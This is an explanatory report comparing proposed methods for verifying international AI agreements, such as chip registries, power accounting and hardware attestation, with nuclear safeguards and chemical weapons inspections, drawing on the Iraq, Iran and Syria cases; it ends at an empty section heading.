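# Verifying AI without physical traces: inspection, registries and attestation compared with nuclear and chemical arms control

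## Verification and the physical traces of AI

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is following a rule that it has accepted or that binds it. Governments have done this for decades in arms control, where the rules cover materials such as uranium and nerve agents. Researchers are now working out how verification could apply to artificial intelligence, where some rules already exist. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training computation), and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements. Four of them would forbid training above a set amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

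Independent checking has lagged behind the rules. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European, American and British approaches all rely on computing figures that developers themselves report.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, use "verify" to mean the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. This standard is demanding, but it does not require certainty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, says in the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that it cannot give absolute assurance. It aims for credible assurance and a risk of early detection that deters violations.

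The evidence can come from an inspection, a registry or an attestation. In an inspection, an inspector counts, measures or tests things on site. A registry is a record of items and their identities, owners and locations, updated when any of these change. An attestation is a signed statement about a device or a computation. A manager can sign one on paper, or the device can sign it with a secret key held inside it, which is called hardware attestation. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, describes three roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

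Registries and attestations are statements that someone still has to verify. Nuclear inspectors verify such statements partly by comparing documents with each other and partly by comparing them with what is in the facility. The IAEA calls a mismatch a "discrepancy", whether it is within an operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between the documents and what an inspector saw. AI gives inspectors much less to weigh or sample, and the open question is how much they can verify from documents alone.

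### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a wine merchant tells the tax office that its warehouse holds 1,000 crates. An auditor visits, counts 1,000 crates, opens twenty at random and finds wine in every one. The declaration is correct, because what the merchant declared is true. But the merchant also rents a second warehouse across town, under a cousin's name, with another 400 crates in it. The declaration is not complete, since completeness means that the merchant left nothing undeclared. The auditor could go back and count the first warehouse every day for a year without learning this. To find the second one, the auditor has to look outside the declaration, for example at the bottler's delivery notes, which show 1,400 crates sent. (That works only if the bottler keeps honest books.)

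Completeness and correctness are standard terms in nuclear safeguards. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies them to AI chips. There, completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that the known chips are doing what their owner declared. Correctness is harder to verify for chips than for stored goods, because a declaration about chips covers what they are doing as well as where they are, and what they are doing can change within the hour. Counting the chips one day doesn't show an inspector what they will be used for the next.

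To check that a declaration is complete, the proposals for AI look for evidence similar to the delivery notes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using documents from the suppliers of data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA already does at nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes "power accounting", in which verifiers would calculate how much electricity the declared chips should draw, compare that with what the site actually draws, and ask about any excess.

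### Chips, training and outputs

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Companies install the chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, as the chips process data. Parshall estimates that a very large training run of 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), spread over two years, would use about 20,000 H100s and draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes.

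Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs such as text, images or computer code. Running one copy takes far less equipment than training, perhaps a few dozen chips according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Popular models still use a lot of hardware because companies run many copies at once.

### The trace at each stage

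Chip factories are the easiest part of AI to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten identify three bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. They judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too big and too complex. Inspectors who want to know how many chips are made therefore have only a few places to monitor.

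Chips are small and hard to detect once they leave the factory. A verifier can measure a chip's speed or check its unique identifier against a list, but only with the chip in hand. A chip that is switched off draws no current and gives off no heat. AI chips are also hard to pick out among other shipments, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to look for imports that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. But this method relies on records rather than physical traces, and smugglers can falsify customs forms.

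At this stage, records account for more chips than physical observation does. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of them, about 3 million, in a catalogue that covers only large sites. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

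Chips become easier to see again when someone gathers them in a data centre and switches them on. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that satellites can detect. The cooling equipment for a thousand looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Parshall considers an even smaller cluster of 16 chips, the largest that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. Real jobs draw about 80% of that, which is roughly 1 kilowatt per chip and 16 for the cluster. Cooling adds roughly 60%, bringing the total to about 26 kilowatts, as much as some twenty American households use. An electricity meter would easily register this load, but about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, so the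 amount of power alone would not identify the cluster. Parshall finds that the flat, round-the-clock load would still reveal nearly any such cluster on its own meter, but not one that shares a meter with a larger business.

Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Computation draws current, gives off heat and generates network traffic, but these signals are ambiguous. According to Ansari, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari also found no published study of how often such readings raise false alarms. Classifiers using more detailed data, such as power use, network bandwidth and chip activity, do better. Ansari reports that they recognised training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the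 work. Measurements can also be taken at the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and other jobs.

A verifier has to catch all of these signals while the job is running. Afterwards the current drops, the next job reuses the memory, and the chip keeps no record of what it did unless someone has set up a log. Later checks therefore depend on a record made while the job ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and keeping a timestamped hash of it, a short fingerprint that an auditor can later compare with the declared work. This would help with correctness only, because the proposal explicitly excludes undeclared chips.

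If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the store is a kilogram short, and the material balance (opening stock plus additions minus removals, compared with the stock present at closing) can show the loss. Model weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, with no shortfall to detect. The only physical property that helps is size. Frontier models can reach terabytes, which, Ansari notes, may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to spot.

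Sastry and colleagues rate the detectability of trained models as low, and they see no nuclear parallel to releasing a model's weights. People can copy weapon designs too, but a design is often not enough to build a bomb. Published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training.

Outputs carry the fewest traces of AI. A person could have typed the same text, and pasting it into a new document leaves the old file's metadata behind. A developer can add a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that a detector can later find, or attach a signed provenance record of who or what made the text. Both are deliberate additions, and the text reads normally without them.

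### Detectable compute and undetectable chips

Much of the case for governing AI through its hardware goes back to Sastry and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that computing power, or compute, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in big buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, whereas nobody can do that with an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and measure their speed. Sastry and colleagues list the concentrated supply chain as a fourth advantage.

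Ansari repeats the three properties but limits the comparison with nuclear arms control. Nuclear material is radioactive and physically detectable at borders, but AI chips are not, so it is harder to notice when someone diverts them. Ansari credits this point to Sastry and colleagues, who add in their appendix on the uranium analogy that many nuclear inspection methods match radioactive emissions to the precise properties of uranium and plutonium. Radiation therefore helps inspectors both find the material and identify it, and chips offer no substitute for either use. In the same appendix, Sastry and colleagues liken chips more closely to the centrifuges that enrich uranium than to the uranium itself, with data as the material being processed.

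The two claims are compatible because they describe different objects. "Detectable" applies to tens of thousands of chips, wired together and running, in a building that may cover several football fields. The contrast with uranium, which gives off radiation in transit as well as in a plant, applies to a single chip or a pallet of chips being moved unpowered. That pallet can cross a border unnoticed. Once its new owner runs it alongside a few thousand others, it can show up in the power demand of a site that is visible by satellite.

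The other two properties also depend on where the chips are and who has them. A verifier can easily count chips in a room it is allowed to enter. Excludability favours whoever holds the chips, so a cloud company can cut off a customer, but a smuggler can also shut out an inspector.

The chance of detecting a violation therefore depends heavily on whether the violator has to gather the chips in one place. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered massively decentralised training technically infeasible, but warned that violations would be harder to detect if training across many sites became more viable. By April 2026, according to Ansari, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it remained unclear whether the method could keep up with frontier models. Parshall's run of 20,000 chips would need a 32-megawatt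 site if kept in one place, and the country has few buildings like that. Split into clusters of 16 chips, it would need 1,250 sites, before any allowance for the efficiency lost in splitting the work. Each site would draw about as much power as twenty homes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

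## Nuclear material under international safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under the agreement, the state keeps a registry of its nuclear material and tells the agency what it has, in what form and where. Inspectors then check the registry against the material. Radiation from uranium and plutonium helps them do this, but without the registry they would not know how much material should be there.

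### From the plant's ledger to the inspector

The accounts start at the facility, where the operator treats the plant as one or more "material balance areas" and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. A fuel factory, for example, weighs every drum of uranium powder on arrival, analyses a sample, and records the result in a ledger. About once a year, staff also take a physical inventory, counting and measuring everything on the premises. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the resulting itemised list, which gives the type of material, its quantity, exact location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), and any changes since the last report.

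The state's nuclear authority sends the IAEA these inventory lists, regular reports of receipts and shipments, and a material balance report that compares each plant's records with the physical count. Because all states report in much the same format, the IAEA can match one plant's shipments with another plant's receipts, even across a border. An operator who wants to hide a delivery therefore needs the sender to leave it out of its reports too.

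Inspectors then visit the plant to compare the ledger with what the state reported, count the items, and measure some of them. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so an inspector can hold a detector against a cylinder and estimate how enriched the contents are. Plutonium emits neutrons in small bursts, which a counter placed around a container can detect. For a more exact figure, inspectors take a few grams and send them to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They also check the plant's layout against the design information the state supplied, in case someone has added a pipe or a room.

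The number of items inspectors measure depends on the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. Both figures allow for some loss during manufacture.

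Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them. If the inspectors will accept a 10% chance of missing the theft, the usual approximation for the number of cans to measure is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of cans, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and d is the number of cans the thief must empty. This gives 88 cans. If each can held only half a kilogram, the thief would have to empty sixteen, and measuring 27 would be enough. The thief could also take a little from every can, so inspectors measure some of the sample much more precisely than the rest.

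Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. After measuring a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving signs of tampering. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector does not have to measure the contents again. Cameras photograph storage ponds and doorways at set intervals, and newer models sign their images cryptographically so that nobody can substitute others. The IAEA accepts this form of hardware attestation because its own staff installed the camera, sealed the housing and come back to examine both. The agency uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for what the seals and cameras maintain. If that continuity is lost, inspectors can no longer rely on the earlier measurement and have to measure the contents again.

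### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period the operator reduces the material balance to a single figure, which the IAEA then evaluates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant might begin the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg and ship 7,950 kg. According to its books, 550 kg should remain. The staff measure 540 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity.

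A plant's records can differ from its measured stock even when nothing is missing. In a store of complete fuel assemblies, staff count the items, so any difference means that someone has lost an assembly or made a mistake. But a plant that dissolves, mixes and presses its material has to measure it at every stage, and every measurement has an error. Some of the plutonium also sticks to the pipes, and some leaves in waste that is hard to analyse. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the uncertainty to expect from a well-run plant as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, and 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which extracts it from spent fuel.

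At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The annual balance therefore cannot distinguish a loss of that size from measurement error.

The 80 kg uncertainty is only one standard deviation, so a loss must be much larger than 80 kg to be detected reliably. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one honest year out of twenty, they must set the alarm threshold at about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A real loss of 80 kg would then trigger the alarm only about 26% of the time, and a loss of 8 kg (one significant quantity) would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The difficulty comes from the size of the plant, since a laboratory that handles 80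 kg a year with the same 1% error has an uncertainty of only 0.8 kg.

Calculating the material balance more often makes sudden thefts easier to detect. The plant would handle about 667 kg a month, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg, so a sudden theft of several significant quantities would be noticeable. A thief could still take 700 grams a month, which adds up to a significant quantity within a year. Adding the monthly balances together does not solve this, because a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every month. At large plants the IAEA therefore also installs its own instruments in the process lines and uses cameras and seals to monitor the routes material could leave by.

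In 2003 Japan disclosed that about 206 kg of plutonium, out of nearly 7,000 kg, was unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant over 25 years. After further study, it attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates of how much plutonium had arrived in the spent fuel, and cut the figure to 59 kg. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

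AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than plutonium in solution because inspectors can count them as whole items, without measurement error. An inspector with access to every chip on a list could reach an exact balance, which is not possible for the plutonium at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

### Swipe sampling

Since the mid-1990s, IAEA inspectors have also collected evidence that does not depend on the operator's accounts. They wipe equipment, floors and ventilation ducts with cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags, and send them to specialised laboratories. Analysts there search for individual particles of uranium or plutonium, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and use a mass spectrometer to measure the proportions of isotopes in each one.

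The method works because enrichment plants leak small amounts of the gas they process, uranium hexafluoride. The escaped gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles that settle on nearby surfaces. Each particle keeps the enrichment level of the gas it came from. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5%, and a cloth wiped on surfaces there picks up a particle at 60%, the state has to explain the difference. Analysts measure the particles one at a time because a few highly enriched ones would barely change the average for the whole cloth. Cleaning doesn't reliably defeat the method, because analysts need only a few particles and the operator would have to remove them all.

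In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow and found particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the equipment, and the IAEA eventually accepted that this was possible. The particles showed that some uranium had reached that level, but not how much. They can also arrive from elsewhere. After inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, the agency concluded that many had probably come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. (Centrifuges are the machines that enrich the gas by spinning it.)

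Swipe samples are most valuable at sites a state never declared. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarises the IAEA's long investigation of four such sites, where Iran had conducted nuclear activities and kept material without reporting either. At three of the four, inspectors found particles of processed uranium years after the work had stopped.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

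Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. During the 1980s inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the fuel for Iraq's research reactors and found it in order. In other buildings at the site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building large enrichment plants elsewhere, at Tarmiya and Sharqat. The main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and which most specialists thought too inefficient for anyone to try again.

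The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to inspect anywhere in the country. In late June inspectors tried to enter a military site near Fallujah and photographed a convoy of trucks leaving with separation equipment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme.

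Iraq's declaration about its reactor fuel had been largely correct, and inspectors had checked it properly, but Iraq had not declared all its nuclear material. In principle, the safeguards agreement covered all such material in the country, and the IAEA could request a "special inspection" at an undeclared location. Routine visits, however, covered only declared material at agreed points in declared plants, so inspectors who visited Tuwaitha for years had no right to enter the building next door. The agency also had little information that could have justified a request for wider access.

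The IAEA responded by asking for design information earlier. Under the old rule, a state normally had to send the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A revised rule, "modified Code 3.1", requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. Inspectors can then watch construction and examine rooms and pipes before concrete covers them.

The larger change was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that states can choose to accept. In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts it declares its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories for centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places and take swipe samples, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. A state with a secret programme now has to keep it consistent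 with a much wider set of records. For instance, a state that makes centrifuge rotors but declares no enrichment plant will have to explain where the rotors went.

The agency also reads what others publish. Krawec describes an internal database, the Open Source Information System, that twice a day gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts and tags them by country and facility. Analysts review the entries by hand and compare them with the state's declarations and inspection results. The Additional Protocol made this information more useful because inspectors who notice an inconsistency can more easily investigate it in person.

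### Iran since 2025

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily for some periods and stopped in February 2021, when it also stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that Iran's failure to give access to monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge, according to Crisis Group. By May 2025 the agency had acknowledged losing this continuity for the programme as a whole, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). But inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium.

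On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States attacked three of them. The IAEA stopped its verification work and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board of Governors, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the last day of normal inspections. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. For the other 8 kg, the agency relied on Iran's declarations and on estimates from the plants' past operating records.

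A year later, the IAEA could not provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. Iran may have moved some of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the agency as the strikes began that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials, and promised to explain them later.

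In Iran, the IAEA now has only commercial satellite images to rely on. They show damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant in March 2026, and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. They also show vehicles coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying, and a few trucks could carry the whole 60% stock.

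Radiation helps inspectors find uranium only at close range, and from orbit uranium in a tunnel is as hard to find as a pallet of AI chips, so the contrast between the two is smaller than it first appears. Uranium's advantage is that it lasts. Inspectors who return to Isfahan could weigh whatever is there, measure its enrichment, and compare the results with the figures from 2025, though they might struggle to explain a shortfall because the bombing may have buried or scattered some of the material. At a data centre that had shut them out for the same period, they could only count the chips.

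The IAEA knows of one of Iran's 22 declared facilities only from Iran's statements. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members in November that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material. Iran said in February that the plant had been attacked, but the agency cannot confirm this.

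Inspectors have regained only partial access. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and that November the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. The next day the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. Verification stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June. For the reporting period that followed, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) cites the agency's finding that Iran gave no access to any nuclear facility. In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, the first referral in 20 years according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File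 to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month, but the plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so visits there do little to answer questions about the 60% stock.

Iran says inspections would help its enemies choose targets. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it argued that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and could use the information for further attacks. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and point out that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Iran has an obvious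 interest in making the argument, but the designers of any verification system that collects the locations of valuable sites will have to answer it. According to Chatham House, without inspectors each government relies on its own intelligence estimates, and negotiators have no agreed facts to start from.

### The track record and its lessons for AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well verification has worked across nuclear arms control. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit their arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each group, Baker found no known major failure of the strongest verification system that states had widely put into practice. For treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, that system is comprehensive safeguards combined with an Additional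 Protocol.

The older, weaker safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although in every case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. According to Baker, Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen the system.

This record is good, but it rests on limited evidence. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under each of the strong systems, and the count would not include violations that nobody detected. The systems also had help. The IAEA depends partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have their own spies and satellites, to find secret nuclear sites. Test bans are easier to verify because an explosion sends out waves and particles that a network of about 300 sensor stations can detect from far away. Iran's case since 2025 doesn't directly contradict the record, because Iran had stopped applying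 its Additional Protocol and is openly refusing access. But the IAEA still cannot say whether anyone has diverted the uranium.

Baker is conditionally optimistic about verifying one AI activity, the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, through one approach, in which mechanisms built into the chips help inspectors check how owners use them. With certain preparations, Baker argues, the main foreseeable difficulties would shrink to levels that states managed in the nuclear case. Here "managed" means that states adopted at least one nuclear verification system despite a difficulty at least as great, and that the system worked.

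Secrecy is one of these difficulties, because companies and governments will worry that inspectors could steal model weights or reveal where data centres are. Baker answers that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that engineers could develop inspection methods that protect the data on the chips. The point about locations was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The United States and the Soviet Union could each deter an attack on their bases, but Iran declared its enrichment plants and they were later bombed. A country that expects its rivals to strike its data centres may therefore be unwilling to disclose where they are.

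Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs for large-scale AI development would be no higher than those states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The estimate assumes that developers cannot evade the rules by using ordinary consumer chips. Baker also concedes that governments currently seem less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear, because they treat AI security as a lower priority.

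The remaining difficulty is that no institution has the authority to inspect. Krawec rates a proposal for data centres to file hardware inventories, modelled on the nuclear ones, as low in feasibility until a central body can demand them. Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers governments can extend quickly once they have the will. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a state, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But this growth can be slow. The IAEA drew up its standard NPT safeguards agreement in the early 1970s, and it took the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme to produce the Additional Protocol in 1997, which Iran has still not ratified.

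## Chemical weapons stocks

Chemical weapons inspectors confirm that stocks have been destroyed, whereas nuclear inspectors confirm that a permitted stock is still in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons and obliges any member that has them to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitors 193 member states. Its inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, can test for the substance itself. In Syria they did so for more than a decade while the government hid part of its stock.

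### Declaration, destruction and testing

A state has 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons, where it stores them, and every factory that has made them since 1946. Inspectors visit the stores, count the shells, bombs and containers against the list, and sample some of the contents. The state then has to destroy everything, usually by burning the agent or breaking it down with water or other chemicals. Inspectors stay at the destruction plant while it operates. They watch the munitions go in, read the meters and test the residue.

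On 7 July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the OPCW (2023) confirmed that its members had irreversibly destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared, a total of 72,304.34 metric tonnes. The total excludes any stocks that governments did not declare.

Inspectors identify a substance with a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a sample into its compounds. The spectrometer then breaks each compound into fragments and measures their masses, which analysts compare with a library of known agents. If a result could lead to an accusation, the OPCW splits the sample between at least two independent laboratories and adds clean samples and samples of known content, so that the laboratories cannot tell which is which. Analysts can also find evidence of an agent that has broken down. Sarin, a nerve agent, decomposes in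 damp soil, but one of the products lasts for years and has almost no other source. British chemists found that product in soil from Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq, four years after an attack there in 1988.

The convention also covers civilian industry, because many weapon ingredients have ordinary uses. For example, a chemical used to make mustard gas is also an ingredient of ballpoint ink. Companies report production above certain amounts, and in a normal year the OPCW inspects about 240 of some 5,000 eligible sites, choosing many of them by weighted lottery. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once in twenty years, although they visit plants handling the riskiest chemicals more often.

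### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, it joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014 for destruction. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) reports that none of those chemicals remain and that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

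Up to this point the case resembles Iraq's reactor fuel, since the declared stock was real and inspectors dealt with it properly. But samples soon suggested that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In the winter of 2014–15 inspectors found traces of nerve-agent ingredients at a military research site where Syria had declared none. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation compared impurities in that sarin with those in an ingredient Syria had handed over in 2014. It concluded that whoever made the sarin had most likely used Syria's original supply of that ingredient, though Syria said none was left.

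A separate OPCW team reported in 2020 on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), a post on a blog about the Arab world, infers that Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* explains that the OPCW's Executive Council likewise took the attacks as proof that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and gave Syria 90 days to correct it. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights.

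Chemical analysis could show that Syria's declaration was false, but it could not locate the remaining weapons. An analyst can learn from a residue which agent was present and sometimes how it was made, but not how many bombs were filled or which warehouse holds them. To find that out, the OPCW needed documents, witnesses and access to sites, all of which the Syrian government controlled. By January 2022 the government had amended its declaration 17 times, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022), and the UN still did not consider it accurate. The OPCW's director-general later described the whole period as one of "obstruction and deception" (OPCW, 2025).

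Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and interviewed people who had worked on the weapons. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information that over 100 more may have been involved. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

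In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Investigators had known for years that Syria must have hidden such weapons, but they found them only once the government helped them look. By then Syria had also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, its envoy told the Security Council, as reported in the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. At the same meeting, France's representative said the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, and Russia's representative accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame.

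Syria's chemical weapons case is still open. Syria added newly found munitions and sites to its declaration on 15 June 2026, and the Executive Council restored its voting rights on 9 July. At the end of June, 19 of the 26 questions that the OPCW had raised about the original declaration were still unresolved. The 2021 decision required Syria to settle all of them before regaining its rights, but as Abdulghany notes, the members created an exception in November 2025 that let the Council take progress into account. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical weapons destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Syria's state news agency reports that in early November inspectors found what they believe is equipment for making or using such weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

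Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect the country's chemical weapons declaration to become fully accurate (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). One reason he gives is that Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. The strikes were meant to keep the contents from extremists, but they also made it harder to establish what had been there.

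### Challenge inspections and the great powers

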